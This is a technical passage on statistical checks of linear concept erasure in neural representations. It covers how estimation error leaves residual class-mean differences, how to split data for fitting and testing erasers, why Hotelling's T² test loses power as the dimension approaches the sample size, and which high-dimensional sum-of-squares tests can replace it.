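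Evaluating a probe trained on the eraser's fitting sample on new data doesn't help, because its output is constant there too. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, report a test AUROC of exactly 0.500 for such probes and treat it only as a check of the algebra. Zhang and colleagues report that a probe's R² on 13,551 held-out galaxies fell from 0.903 to −0.000025 after erasure. The 95% interval lies entirely below zero, which is consistent with a constant prediction, whose R² can never be positive. They most likely trained this probe on the same galaxies they used to fit the eraser, in which case its score was automatic. The covariances on the held-out galaxies would have been more informative.

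Cross-validating a probe within the fitting sample can even give results below chance. Suppose the fitting sample has 100,000 vectors with 768 dimensions and two equally large classes, and an analyst trains a probe on four fifths of the sample and tests it on the rest. The class means are equal over the whole sample after erasure, so any difference between them in the training part comes with an opposite difference, four times as large, in the test part. A probe that uses the training part's mean difference as its weights would have a calculated AUROC of about 0.40.

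### The difference that remains on new data

He and colleagues give an order-of-magnitude argument for the size of the residual mean difference. It uses whitened coordinates, in which the covariance within each class is approximately the identity matrix. Let δ be the population difference between the class means before erasure, and let eₙ be the error in its estimate, so that δ̂ₙ = δ + eₙ. With a share p of women among the n fitting vectors, each coordinate of eₙ has variance

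1/(np) + 1/(n(1 − p)) = 1/(np(1 − p)).

Let Q be the projection that deletes the direction of δ̂ₙ and keeps everything perpendicular to it. Then Qδ̂ₙ = 0, and the population difference after erasure is

Qδ = Q(δ̂ₙ − eₙ) = −Qeₙ.

The residual is therefore the part of the estimation error that lies outside the deleted direction. It has d − 1 independent coordinates, each with the variance above, so its squared length is about

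(d − 1) / (np(1 − p)).

Lengths in whitened coordinates are Mahalanobis distances, so this is also the squared distance D² that remains between the classes. It is the same for mean projection and LEACE because both delete the same direction.

The formula does not depend on the strength of the original signal. A longer δ makes the estimated direction more accurate, but a given angular error leaves a residual proportional to the length of δ, so the two effects cancel. The formula assumes that δ is long compared with eₙ. For a weaker signal with an original squared distance D², the residual is closer to D²v/(D² + v), where v is the value from the formula. The residual can't exceed D², so it is zero if the class means were already equal.

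If the classes are normally distributed, a probe whose weights point exactly along the residual has an AUROC of Φ(D/√2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. He et al. use this value as a rough upper reference because an actual probe has to estimate the direction from its own training data and will get it somewhat wrong.

The biographies have 256,000 fitting vectors and BERT has 767 usable dimensions, so the formula gives a D of 0.11 and a reference AUROC of 0.53. The residual is much larger when one class is rare, because np(1 − p) is then roughly the number of vectors in the rare class. The chest X-ray collection that He and colleagues used has 19,237 images, and 1,423 of them show a chest tube. Their splits leave about 11,000 images for fitting an eraser, including about 820 with a tube. In 768 dimensions, this gives a D of about 1 and a reference AUROC of about 0.76.

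### Experiments with separate fitting data

Jin and colleagues measured the residual in synthetic data where the true direction is known. They drew vectors from a 1,024-dimensional standard normal distribution and labelled each by the sign of its first coordinate. They fitted a mean projection on up to 8,000 of these vectors, half from each class. After the edit, they trained a logistic probe on 2,000 other vectors and evaluated it on 2,000 more. They repeated the experiment with ten random seeds.

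| Vectors used to fit the eraser | AUROC of the fresh probe |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.881 |
| 1,000 | 0.754 |
| 2,000 | 0.683 |
| 4,000 | 0.622 |
| 8,000 | 0.572 |
| True direction deleted | 0.499 |

Deleting one direction is enough to remove all the information in this example, so everything the fresh probe detects comes from estimation error. With 8,000 fitting vectors, the formula's version for weaker signals gives a reference AUROC of about 0.69. Estimating the residual's direction from only 2,000 vectors lowers the expected AUROC to about 0.58, close to the 0.572 observed in the last result.

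The same pattern appeared in features from V-JEPA 2, a video encoder from Meta. The concept was whether a hand is touching an object, and the eraser was LEACE with a covariance estimate shrunk towards a multiple of the identity. On still images, the AUROC of a fresh probe fell from 0.876 with 100 fitting examples to 0.647 with 6,000. On moments from videos, it fell from 0.927 with 100 examples to 0.626 with 4,000. Jin and colleagues repeated this over five partitions of the data, keeping each source video within one part. At the largest fitting sizes, the standard deviation across partitions was below 0.014.

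The synthetic results show that estimation error alone can leave enough signal to produce the AUROC of 0.65. An analyst could easily misread this score as evidence that the encoder stores the concept in several directions and that the eraser should delete more of them. Collecting more fitting data would reduce the residual signal without deleting anything else from the representation.

Fitting the eraser on a larger sample brings probe performance on held-out data much closer to chance. He and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 face photographs of 10,177 people, labeled for attributes such as smiling. They fitted LEACE on roughly 93,000 images per fold, trained logistic probes on about 23,000 others, and evaluated the probes on images of people who appeared in neither set. The average AUROC was between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on which of four image encoders produced the representations.

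The formula gives a reference AUROC of 0.55 for an attribute that half the images have, and 0.62 for one that only 5% have, about the rarest in the study. Allowing for the probe's estimation error lowers these values to about 0.52 and 0.55, so the observed averages are somewhat high. One likely reason is that CelebA has about 20 images per person. Images of the same person resemble each other, so 93,000 CelebA images determine the class means less precisely than 93,000 independent images would.

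### How the size of the test sample affects the result

The noncentrality parameter λ from the previous section determines how often Hotelling's test detects the residual. With the same share p of women in the test sample, m₀m₁/m equals mp(1 − p), so

λ ≈ mp(1 − p) · (d − 1)/(np(1 − p)) = (m/n)(d − 1).

The class shares and the original signal both cancel out. If the class means were equal, T² would average about d − 1 in a large test sample. Estimation error raises that average to about (d − 1)(1 + m/n).

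The following figures are calculated for normal data in 768 dimensions and an eraser fitted on 100,000 vectors, half from each class. The residual D is 0.175, and the reference AUROC is 0.55. At the 5% level, the test rejects equal means 9% of the time with 2,000 test vectors, 23% with 5,000 and 97% with 20,000. It rejects half the time at about 9,000. (A normal approximation that ignores the uncertainty in the covariance matrix gives roughly 8,400.) The eraser is the same in every case, so an analyst could make rejection unlikely or almost certain by choosing the size of the test sample.

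For large samples, the normal approximation implies that the test rejects half the time when m/n is about 1.645 · √(2/(d − 1)). This ratio is 8.4% for 768 dimensions and 3.6% for 4,096, so a smaller share of test data is enough to cause a rejection in a higher-dimensional representation.

Collecting more data in the same proportions doesn't change this. With 90,000 fitting vectors and 10,000 test vectors, the test rejects about 64% of the time. With ten times as many of each, the erasure is more accurate and the residual D² is only a tenth as large, but the test still rejects about 67% of the time because the larger test sample makes it more sensitive.

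With 256,000 biographies for fitting and 98,000 for testing, m/n is 0.38. The expected T² is about 1,070, compared with about 770 if the class means were equal, so the test is almost certain to reject equality. But even a probe pointing exactly along the residual mean difference would have an AUROC of only 0.53.

### What to conclude from a rejection

A rejection on new data means that the fitted eraser does not guard gender exactly, which is expected of an eraser estimated from a sample. If the original means differ and the data are continuous, the estimated direction almost never matches the true one exactly, so the null hypothesis is false before the test is run. A failure to reject then mostly means that m/n is small.

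A more useful comparison is between the residual and the estimation error we should expect. Write eₘ for the error in the mean difference of the unedited test sample. In whitened coordinates, the observed difference after erasure is

Q(δ + eₘ) = Q(eₘ − eₙ).

If the samples are independent, the two errors are too. Each coordinate of their difference has variance (1/m + 1/n)/(p(1 − p)), which is 1 + m/n times the variance the ordinary test assumes. Dividing T² by 1 + m/n corrects for this, and the rest of the procedure stays the same. If the class shares differ between the samples, the divisor is 1 + (m₀m₁/m)/(n₀n₁/n), where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of men and women in the fitting sample.

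For the biographies, dividing the expected 1,070 by 1.38 gives about 770, which corresponds to an F of about 1, so estimation error alone can explain why the uncorrected test rejects. If the corrected test also rejects, something else has gone wrong. The fitting and test data may come from different populations, or the eraser may have deleted a direction other than the sample mean difference or been applied to the wrong layer. Dependence between vectors can also inflate T², as a later section explains. When the original signal is weak, the correction is too large because the residual is smaller than the formula implies.

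An eraser can pass the corrected test even if it erases poorly. The chest-tube eraser could pass with a D of about 1, because a residual that large is unsurprising with so few positive examples. Whether a residual is tolerable depends on how the representation will be used, so judging it requires an equivalence margin chosen in advance.

If the m test vectors are a random subset of the fitting sample, the errors in Q(eₘ − eₙ) partly cancel, and the variance is proportional to 1/m − 1/n instead of 1/m + 1/n. T² then averages about (d − 1)(1 − m/n). For example, testing on half of the fitting sample halves the expected T² and makes a rejection almost impossible.

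### How to split the data

Comparing Hotelling's test with a trained probe requires splitting the labelled data into three parts. Jin and colleagues split their data this way for their probes, as did He and colleagues, whose CelebA experiments give an idea of suitable sizes.

| Part | Use | Images in the CelebA experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting sample | Estimate the eraser | about 93,000 |
| Probe sample | Train the comparison probe on edited vectors | about 23,000 |
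| Test sample | Compute T² and evaluate the probe | about 32,000 |

If no probe is being trained for comparison, the probe sample can be added to the test sample, since Hotelling's test needs no training data. The fitting sample should usually be the largest because the residual D² shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Any standardisation of the coordinates should use means and variances from the fitting sample. Refitting the eraser on the test sample would make the class means there equal by construction.

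All data from one source should go into the same part. If photographs of one person appear in both the fitting and the test sample, the two mean differences share some of their error, and T² comes out too small. He and colleagues therefore split CelebA by person and the X-rays by patient. Jin and colleagues split by source video, which also kept paired frames together (one at the moment of touch, the other half a second earlier). For words, the natural unit is the sentence or the document. Grouping prevents leakage between the parts, but vectors within the test sample can still depend on each other.

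Choosing an eraser's settings is part of fitting it. An engineer who tries several layers or covariance estimates and keeps the one that passes on the test sample has used that sample for selection, so the reported p-value is too optimistic. Jin and colleagues disclose that their project had evaluated 1,865 configurations on official test data, and they do not treat those results as confirmation. He and colleagues explored their ideas on 20% of the people in CelebA and did not open the other 80% until they had fixed their hypotheses and analysis plan.

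If labelled data are scarce, cross-fitting lets the analyst test on every vector. With five folds, the analyst fits an eraser on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each fold has been used for testing once. Each test evaluates a different eraser, and the p-values are not independent because the fitting samples overlap. The average residual still indicates how well the method works at that fitting sample size. For a strong signal, a final eraser fitted on all the data should have a D² about 20% smaller, since its fitting sample is 25% larger.

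The test should also use the same kind of vectors that the eraser is meant to protect. Zhang and colleagues fitted their eraser on activations averaged over all of a galaxy's tokens (the small pieces into which the model divides its input). The guarantee therefore covers these averages, but individual tokens may still carry a linear signal. A result at one layer also does not carry over to the next. A probe could not predict spatial extent from the edited activations, but one attention step later a new probe predicted it with an R² of 0.909, compared with 0.912 without erasure.

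To erase a concept at every layer, *LEACE* introduced concept scrubbing, which fits the erasers from the first layer to the last, each on activations that the earlier erasers have already changed. Test inputs have to pass through the same erasers in the same order. The experiments used one slice of 2²² tokens (about 4.2 million) for fitting and another of the same size for evaluation. With samples of equal size, estimation error alone would double the expected T², even if all the tokens were independent.

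When the goal is to protect a fixed collection, such as X-ray embeddings that a hospital is about to release, the hospital can fit the eraser on the whole collection. The class means of the released vectors are then exactly equal, so checking them takes only arithmetic, not a statistical test. He and colleagues compared this approach with fitting on other patients. A logistic probe's AUROC for chest tubes fell from 0.608 to 0.564 among images without a collapsed lung and from 0.604 to 0.530 among images with one. The remaining leakage was within subgroups, which equal overall means do not rule out. If the hospital later adds patients, their vectors are new data, and the residual formula applies to them again.

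## How the test fails as the dimension nears the sample size

Hotelling's test stays valid as long as m is at least d + 2, but it stops being useful well before that limit. As d approaches m, the pooled covariance matrix S becomes a poor estimate of the true covariance, and the test loses power. With 1,000 test vectors and 990 dimensions, it detects a sizeable difference between class means barely more often than it raises a false alarm. (After an erasure, d here means the retained rank r.)

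### How inverting the covariance amplifies noise

T² divides the squared gap between class means in each direction by the sample variance in that direction. Suppose the true within-class variance is 1 in every direction, which whitening can arrange without changing T². The eigenvalues of S are the sample variances along its principal directions, and they would all be close to 1 if m were far larger than d. Bai and Saranadasa (1996) point out in *Effect of High Dimension* that when d is a fixed fraction y of the sample size, the eigenvalues spread from (1 − √y)² to (1 + √y)², however large the sample is. The largest eigenvalue is 3.7 times the smallest at y = 0.1, 34 times at y = 0.5 and about 1,400 times at y = 0.9.

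The test fails because of the small eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix. At y = 0.9 the smallest is about 0.0026, so T² multiplies the squared gap in that direction by about 380 when the correct factor is 1. Chance determines which directions get these large weights, so they are no more likely than others to contain the real difference between the classes. *An Improvement on the Hotelling T² Test* (2022) adds that such a badly conditioned matrix makes the computation numerically unstable.

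We can work out the loss of power from the averages of 1/ℓ and 1/ℓ² over the eigenvalues ℓ of S. *Central limit theorem for Hotelling's T² statistic under large dimension* (Pan and Zhou, 2008) gives these averages for large samples as 1/(1 − y) and 1/(1 − y)³, respectively.

- A difference between the population means adds λ to T² when the covariance is known, where λ is the noncentrality parameter mp(1 − p)D² and p is the share of women. The eigenvectors of S point in random directions relative to this difference, so with an estimated covariance it adds about λ/(1 − y).
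- If the means are equal, T² has a standard deviation of √(2d) when the covariance is known and about √(2d/(1 − y)³) when it is estimated.

At y = 0.9 the estimated covariance makes the signal 10 times larger and the noise about 32 times larger. The ratio of signal to noise is

λ · √((1 − y)/(2d)),

which is √(1 − y) times its value for a known covariance.

The same loss affects the denominator of the F statistic, which averages only m − d − 1 squared normal variables. The denominator typically varies by about 5% around its mean when there are 899 of these variables and by about 47% when there are nine, so the threshold for rejection has to be higher with nine.

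### Bai and Saranadasa's power formula

Bai and Saranadasa derived the power of the two-sample test for normal data when d/m tends to a limit between 0 and 1. In the notation used here, with y = d/(m − 2), the result is

power ≈ Φ(−z + p(1 − p) · D² · √((m − 2)(1 − y)/(2y))),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and z is 1.645 for a test at the 5% level. Apart from the negligible difference between m and m − 2, the second term is the signal-to-noise ratio above. It contains two separate costs of dimension. The y in the denominator is there because more coordinates add more noise to T², which would happen even with a known covariance. The factor 1 − y is the price of estimating the covariance, and it takes the power down to the false-alarm rate as y approaches 1.

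The formula implies that for a fixed D, if d/m stays at some value below 1, the test's power approaches 1 as the sample grows, because the second term grows in proportion to √m. However, m may have to be very large for the power to get close to 1. By contrast, *Mean Test with Fewer Observation than Dimension and Ratio Unbiased Estimator* (Jiang and Li, 2021) describes the test as inconsistent when dimension and sample size are comparable, meaning that its power would not approach 1 as the sample grows.

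Bai and Saranadasa also simulated the test on 45 normally distributed vectors, 25 in one class and 20 in the other, with 1,000 repetitions for each setting. With an identity covariance and D just under 1, Hotelling's test rejected 65% of the time in 4 dimensions and 7% of the time in 40.

Their formula is unreliable in samples this small because it assumes a small D and many degrees of freedom in the denominator. At a D of 2.9 in 40 dimensions, it gives a power of 85%, but the simulated power was 33%. The noncentral F distribution also gives 33%, so it is better for planning a test. A D of 2.9 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.98 along the best direction, so the test missed an almost complete separation of the classes two times out of three. Bai and Saranadasa's replacement statistic, which does not invert a covariance matrix, detected the separation in every run.

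### Power with 1,000 test vectors

The table below is for 1,000 normally distributed test vectors, 500 from each class, and a D of 0.5. A probe along the best direction would have an AUROC of 0.64, which most people would consider a failed erasure. The noncentrality parameter λ is 62.5 in every row. The fourth column gives the test's power, calculated from the noncentral F distribution. The last column gives the power of the corresponding chi-square test, which uses the true covariance instead of S.

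| d | Denominator degrees of freedom | 5% threshold for F | Power of Hotelling's test | Bai and Saranadasa's formula | Power with known covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 899 | 1.26 | 96% | 99% | 97% |
| 500 | 499 | 1.16 | 37% | 40% | 60% |
| 900 | 99 | 1.30 | 11% | 12% | 42% |
| 990 | 9 | 2.71 | 6% | 6% | 40% |

At 100 dimensions, estimating the covariance barely reduces the power of Hotelling's test. At 500 dimensions, the test has lost most of its power, even though there are still twice as many vectors as dimensions. From 500 to 990 dimensions, the power with a known covariance falls by only a third, so most of the decline in Hotelling's test over that range comes from inverting the estimated covariance, S.

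The formula is slightly too optimistic, most visibly in the first row, because it assumes that T² varies equally whether or not the means differ. In fact, T² varies more when they do.

### Data that are not normal

The loss of power is not a side effect of non-normal data, since all the calculations so far assume normality. Non-normality could cause a different problem, a wrong p-value. Pan and Zhou studied this in the same one-sample setting as Li and colleagues, assuming a finite fourth moment and a ratio d/m that tends to a limit c between 0 and 1. If the hypothesised mean is correct, T²/m is then approximately normal, with

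mean c/(1 − c) and variance 2c/((1 − c)³m).

The limit does not depend on the shape of the data's distribution, so it is the same as for normal data. The F distribution also has this limit, so p-values computed from it become accurate in large samples.

Pan and Zhou simulated normal, exponential and Poisson data to see how large the dimension and sample size must be for the approximation to work. They drew 5,000 samples in each setting and judged the approximation already good at 100 dimensions and 200 observations. All their simulations used twice as many observations as dimensions, so the results don't show how well the approximation works when d/m is close to 1.

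For symmetric distributions with finite variance, the result of Li and colleagues on the F approximation holds even if the difference k between sample size and dimension stays fixed as the sample grows. Under the null hypothesis, T² divided by the squared sample size then behaves like 1 divided by a chi-square variable with k degrees of freedom. The middle 90% of this distribution spans a factor of about 5 for k = 9 and nearly 1,000 for k = 1. A real difference in means has to stand out against that variation.

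In large samples of this kind, the test still rejects a true null hypothesis at about the intended rate. An analyst who checks only the false-alarm rate, for instance by shuffling the labels, would not notice that the test has hardly any power.

### When there are at least as many dimensions as samples

The deviations of m vectors from their two class means span at most m − 2 dimensions. Once d reaches m − 1, S therefore has no inverse, and the denominator of F has no degrees of freedom left, as *Hotelling's test for highly correlated data* (2010) notes.

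When the dimension d is at least m − 1, where m is the number of vectors, a linear probe can fit any labels perfectly, provided the vectors are in general position. An exact fit requires wᵀxᵢ + b = zᵢ for every vector, which gives m equations in d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and the bias. General position here means that no vector is a weighted average of the others, with negative weights allowed. This excludes duplicates, for example, since no probe can give the same vector two different labels.

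If three points in a plane do not lie on one line, a straight line can separate them under any of the eight ways of giving them two labels. In the same way, a hyperplane can perfectly separate 700 biographies in 766 dimensions by gender, by whether the subject's name has an even number of letters, or by labels assigned at random. For gender, there is always a direction along which all the women in the sample share one value and all the men share another.

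The least-squares probe then has an R² of 1 for every labelling. By the regression identity, T² = (m − 2) · R²/(1 − R²). The denominator is zero, so T² is undefined whether or not the concept has been erased.

Classifying every training vector correctly is easier than reproducing the labels exactly, so logistic probes can separate random labels in even larger samples. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted how many labellings of points in general position a linear classifier can separate. A probe with a bias can separate half of the labellings when m = 2(d + 1), which is 1,538 vectors in 768 dimensions. An approximation in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* gives 84% at 1,500 vectors and 6% at 1,600. With fewer than about 1,450 vectors, a logistic probe can therefore reach 100% training accuracy on almost any labels.

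### Why a pseudoinverse does not help

Software that replaces S⁻¹ with a pseudoinverse will still return a number when d is m − 1 or more. The pseudoinverse discards every direction in which the sample has no within-class variance, including the one that separates the classes perfectly. The statistic then uses only the part of the mean difference that lies within the m − 2 dimensions spanned by the within-class deviations.

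Computing T² with a pseudoinverse does not give a result that follows the F distribution, whose second degrees of freedom, m − d − 1, would be zero or negative. For normal data with equal means and an identity covariance, this version of T² averages (m − 2)²/(d − m + 1). With 1,000 vectors, the average is about 950 in 2,048 dimensions and 320 in 4,096, so the statistic gets smaller as the dimension grows.

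The pseudoinverse version of the test also depends on the choice of coordinates. Rescaling one coordinate changes which directions the pseudoinverse leaves out and how it weights the rest. Mean projection and LEACE can therefore give different results under this version, although their outputs contain the same linear information about gender and give identical p-values under the ordinary test.

A test that uses a pseudoinverse can still be valid, but it needs its own reference distribution in place of the ordinary F table. Srivastava (2007) developed such a test for a single sample of normal vectors with fewer observations than dimensions.

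### How many samples the classical test needs

The table below shows how many independent test vectors Hotelling's test needs at common representation sizes. The minimum is the smallest m for which the F distribution is defined. The other columns give approximate sample sizes for 80% power at the 5% level, calculated from the noncentral F distribution for normal data with classes of equal size. A D of 0.5 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.64 along the best direction, and a D of 0.2 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.56.

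| d | Minimum m | m to detect D = 0.5 | m to detect D = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 770 | 2,100 | 10,700 |
| 2,048 | 2,050 | 3,900 | 17,600 |
| 4,096 | 4,098 | 6,300 | 25,300 |
| 8,192 | 8,194 | 10,800 | 36,800 |

For other cases, setting the power in Bai and Saranadasa's formula to 80% gives approximately

m(m − d) = 2d · (2.49/(p(1 − p)D²))².

The solutions are 2% to 6% below the values in the table. The formula also gives a larger required sample when the concept is rare. If only 5% of the vectors have the attribute, p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 to 0.0475, and detecting a D of 0.5 in 768 dimensions takes about 8,600 vectors instead of about 2,000.

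A sample five times the dimension is a reasonable target, because √(1 − y) is then 0.89 and estimating the covariance lowers the signal-to-noise ratio by only about a tenth. The loss is 29% at twice the dimension and 70% at 1.1 times. This target limits only the loss from estimating S, and detecting small differences between class means requires more data, as the last column of the table shows for 768 dimensions.

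These counts assume independent vectors. Ten thousand word vectors from 500 documents may carry much less information than 10,000 vectors from separate documents.

The 98,000 test biographies are more than enough for BERT's 768 dimensions, but many other datasets have far too few samples for their dimension. Jiang and Li mention a widely used set of colon tissue measurements with 2,000 gene expression levels for 62 samples. An interpretability experiment with 300 hand-written prompts and 4,096-dimensional activations would also have too few samples, and no choice of eraser would make T² computable.

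### What a non-rejection is worth

A non-rejection supports the claim of erasure only to the extent that it occurs more often when the class means are equal than when they differ. Suppose an analyst considers equal means and a D of 0.5 equally likely before running the test. With 1,000 vectors and 100 dimensions, the test fails to reject 95% of the time if the means are equal and 4% of the time if D is 0.5. A non-rejection therefore raises the probability of equal means from 50% to about 96%. With 990 dimensions, the two rates are 95% and 94%, and the probability rises only to 50.3%.

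Running the same test on the unedited vectors reveals this weakness. If Hotelling's test can't detect gender before the erasure, its failure to detect gender afterwards isn't evidence that the eraser worked. With 1,000 vectors and 990 dimensions, the test would reject on the unedited vectors only about a third of the time, even if their D were 2, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92.

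## Sum-of-squares tests for more dimensions than samples

A test can avoid inverting S by using the squared length of the difference between sample means, ‖δ̂‖², in place of T². This can be computed for any dimension and sample size, so a sum-of-squares test still works on 300 vectors of 4,096 numbers. But the test ignores how much the vectors vary in each direction. If a few directions hold most of the variance, their noise can hide a difference that a linear probe would easily detect.

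### Removing the length that comes from noise

Let Σ₁ be the covariance matrix of the women's vectors, Σ₀ that of the men's, and δ the population difference between the class means. After erasure, δ is the residual mean difference. The trace of a matrix, written tr, is the sum of its diagonal entries, so tr(Σ₁) is the total variance of the women's vectors. Sampling error gives δ̂ some length even when δ is zero:

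E‖δ̂‖² = ‖δ‖² + tr(Σ₁)/m₁ + tr(Σ₀)/m₀.

With 500 women and 500 men in 768 dimensions of unit variance, noise contributes about 3.07 to the sum of squares, and a D of 0.5 contributes only 0.25. Every sum-of-squares test has to remove the noise contribution.

Arthur Dempster's test of 1958 divides by it. Hu and Bai (2015), in *A review of 20 years of naive tests of significance*, describe how the test works. Dempster rotated the m data vectors into m new ones. One of them carries the overall mean, another is √(m₀m₁/m) · δ̂, and the other m − 2 contain only noise. The squared lengths of the noise vectors average tr(S), which leads to the ratio

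(m₀m₁/m) · ‖δ̂‖² / tr(S).

If the class means are equal and the classes share a covariance matrix Σ, this ratio approximately follows an F distribution with ν and ν(m − 2) degrees of freedom, where

ν = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²).

The number ν acts as an effective dimension. It equals d when the variance is the same in every direction and approaches 1 when one direction has almost all the variance.

Bai and Saranadasa, whose replacement for Hotelling's test came up in the previous section, subtracted the noise instead. Their statistic is

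M = ‖δ̂‖² − (m/(m₀m₁)) · tr(S).

They divided M by an estimate of its standard deviation and compared the result with a normal distribution. The pooled matrix S causes trouble when the classes differ in both size and spread. If p is the share of women, the expected value of M exceeds ‖δ‖² by about

(1 − 2p)(tr Σ₁ − tr Σ₀) / (p(1 − p)m).

Suppose 5% of the vectors have the concept, and these vectors have 10% more variance than the others in each of 768 otherwise identical directions. A nominal 5% test would then reject equal means about half the time when the means are equal, however large the sample. This is a realistic worry after erasure, which can leave the classes with different spreads.

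### Chen and Qin's statistic

Chen and Qin (2010), in *A Two-Sample Test for High-Dimensional Data with Applications to Gene-Set Testing*, built an estimate of ‖δ‖² that has no such bias. Write xᵢ for the women's vectors and yⱼ for the men's. The statistic is

T = Σᵢ≠ⱼ xᵢᵀxⱼ / (m₁(m₁ − 1)) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ yᵢᵀyⱼ / (m₀(m₀ − 1)) − 2 Σᵢ,ⱼ xᵢᵀyⱼ / (m₁m₀).

Expanding ‖δ̂‖² gives almost the same sums, but also includes the product of each vector with itself. The vectors of two different women are independent, so their product has expected value ‖μ₁‖². The product of a woman's vector with itself has expected value ‖μ₁‖² + tr(Σ₁), because the vector's deviation from the mean gets squared. T leaves out these self-products, so its three terms have expected values ‖μ₁‖², ‖μ₀‖² and −2μ₁ᵀμ₀, which add up to ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖² = ‖δ‖². This holds for any pair of covariance matrices and any class sizes of at least two.

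In practice nobody needs to loop over pairs, since some algebra shows that

T = ‖δ̂‖² − tr(S₁)/m₁ − tr(S₀)/m₀,

where S₁ and S₀ are the sample covariance matrices of the two classes. T can be negative, which means that the sample means are closer together than noise usually leaves them. When the classes have the same size, T equals M, and the two tests then differ only in how they estimate the variance. Hu and Bai attribute the better performance of Chen and Qin's test in simulations to its variance estimate.

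If the means are equal, the variance of T is

2 tr(Σ₁²)/(m₁(m₁ − 1)) + 2 tr(Σ₀²)/(m₀(m₀ − 1)) + 4 tr(Σ₁Σ₀)/(m₁m₀).

The traces appear because the product of two independent vectors with mean zero and covariance Σ₁ has variance tr(Σ₁²). To estimate tr(Σ₁²), Chen and Qin take each pair of different women, compute

xₖᵀ(xⱼ − x̄) · xⱼᵀ(xₖ − x̄),

where x̄ is the mean of all the other women, and average over the pairs. Leaving both vectors out of x̄ keeps the factors independent. The estimate of tr(Σ₁Σ₀) does the same with pairs of one woman and one man, centring each vector on the mean of the rest of its class. The test rejects equal means at the 5% level when T divided by its estimated standard deviation exceeds 1.645.

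Adding the same vector to all the data leaves T unchanged but affects the variance estimate. A class mean μ₁ far from the origin adds μ₁ᵀΣ₁μ₁/(m₁ − 2) to the estimate of tr(Σ₁²) on average, which makes the test less likely to reject. Subtracting the fitting sample's overall mean from every test vector beforehand removes most of this error.

Hu and Bai extend Chen and Qin's T to more than two classes, such as parts of speech. Their statistic adds up the squared distances between all pairs of class means and subtracts (k − 1) · tr(Sᵢ)/mᵢ for each of the k classes. Its expected value is the sum of the squared distances between the population means, and for two classes it equals T.

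### Conditions and power

Chen and Qin's proof that T is approximately normal does not limit the dimension relative to the sample size, and it allows the classes to have different covariance matrices. It does assume that neither class becomes a vanishing share of the data, and that each vector is a linear mixture of at least d hidden variables with finite fourth moments, which behave like independent variables in products of up to eight factors. The condition that matters most for neural representations concerns the spread of variance across directions. With a common covariance matrix, it requires

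tr(Σ⁴) / tr(Σ²)² → 0.

This means the largest eigenvalue of Σ has to be small compared with √tr(Σ²). The ratio is 1/√d when all d directions have the same variance and 1 when a single direction has all the variance.

For a small difference between the means, Chen and Qin show that

power ≈ Φ(−z + mp(1 − p) · ‖δ‖² / √(2 tr(Σ̃²))),

where z is 1.645 for a test at the 5% level and Σ̃ = (1 − p)Σ₁ + pΣ₀. The power therefore depends on the squared Euclidean distance between the class means relative to the square root of the trace of the squared covariance. Dempster's test and Bai and Saranadasa's have the same approximate power when the covariances are equal.

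If Σ is the identity matrix, ‖δ‖² is D² and the second term is mp(1 − p)D²/√(2d). This is the signal-to-noise ratio of Hotelling's test without the factor √(1 − y). Detecting a D of 0.5 in 4,096 dimensions with 80% power then takes about 3,700 vectors, compared with 6,300 for Hotelling's test. The experiment with 300 prompts also becomes possible, although it can reliably detect only large differences. With two equal classes, the test would detect a D of 2 about 94% of the time, a D of 1 about 21% and a D of 0.5 about 8%.

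### Adjusting for the scale of each coordinate

A coordinate measured on a large scale contributes more to ‖δ̂‖² than the others, whether or not it says anything about gender. Srivastava and Du (2008) therefore divided each coordinate's squared gap by its variance. Let V be the diagonal matrix of the pooled sample variances. Their statistic,

(m₀m₁/m) · δ̂ᵀV⁻¹δ̂,

is the sum of the squared t-statistics of all d coordinates. For normal data with equal means, each squared t-statistic averages (m − 2)/(m − 4), so they subtracted d(m − 2)/(m − 4). They then divided by the square root of

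2(tr(R²) − d²/(m − 2)) · (1 + tr(R²)/d^(3/2)),

where R is the sample correlation matrix, and compared the result with a normal distribution. In the power formula, δᵀV⁻¹δ takes the place of ‖δ‖² and the population correlation matrix takes the place of Σ̃.

Feng and Sun (2015), in *A Note on High Dimensional Two Sample Mean Test*, compared tests of this kind on 15 vectors per class in 800 dimensions. When they built half of the coordinates from noise with four times the variance of the rest, Chen and Qin's test had less power than the tests that standardise. They also studied a later version of Srivastava and Du's test that allows unequal covariances, and found that its statistic drifted above zero as the dimension grew from 25 to 800, even though the means were equal. The theory for that test requires d to be much smaller than m².

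The drift comes from using the same vectors to compute the numerator and the variance in the denominator. Feng and Sun's own statistic takes two vectors from each class at a time and estimates the variances from the remaining vectors, so the numerator and denominator are independent and the expected value under equal means is exactly zero. They also warn that the statistic in an earlier leave-out test by Park and Ayyala has a positive expected value under equal means if the class variances differ and the overall mean is far from zero, as can happen with erased representations.

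A simpler option when testing an eraser is to standardise the test vectors with the fitting sample's variances and then apply Chen and Qin's test. Because these variances are fixed numbers, T is an unbiased estimate of the squared distance in the rescaled coordinates.

### When a few directions hold most of the variance

Even after the coordinates are standardised, correlations between them can make the variance much larger in some directions than in others. Jin and colleagues measured the condition number of the covariance matrix, the ratio of its largest to its smallest positive eigenvalue, for V-JEPA 2 features with 1,024 standardised coordinates. It was about 91,000 for 17,206 still images of hands and about 310,000 for 11,564 video frames. If the true variance were equal in every direction, sampling error would produce a ratio of only about 3 at these sample sizes.

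The eigenvalues of a covariance matrix of 1,024 standardised coordinates sum to 1,024, so none can exceed 1,024. For the still images, the smallest eigenvalue must therefore be below 0.012. If the class means differed by 0.1 in that direction, D would be at least 0.94, but ‖δ‖² would grow by only 0.01. A linear probe with large enough weights could use this difference, but the difference would hardly affect a sum-of-squares test.

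A large condition number does not by itself violate Chen and Qin's condition, since one tiny eigenvalue is enough to produce it. The more useful number is

ω₁ = λ₁ / √tr(Σ²),

where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the within-class covariance. An analyst can estimate it from the fitting sample after erasure, and should do so for each model and layer, because measurements on one video encoder may not apply to a language model.

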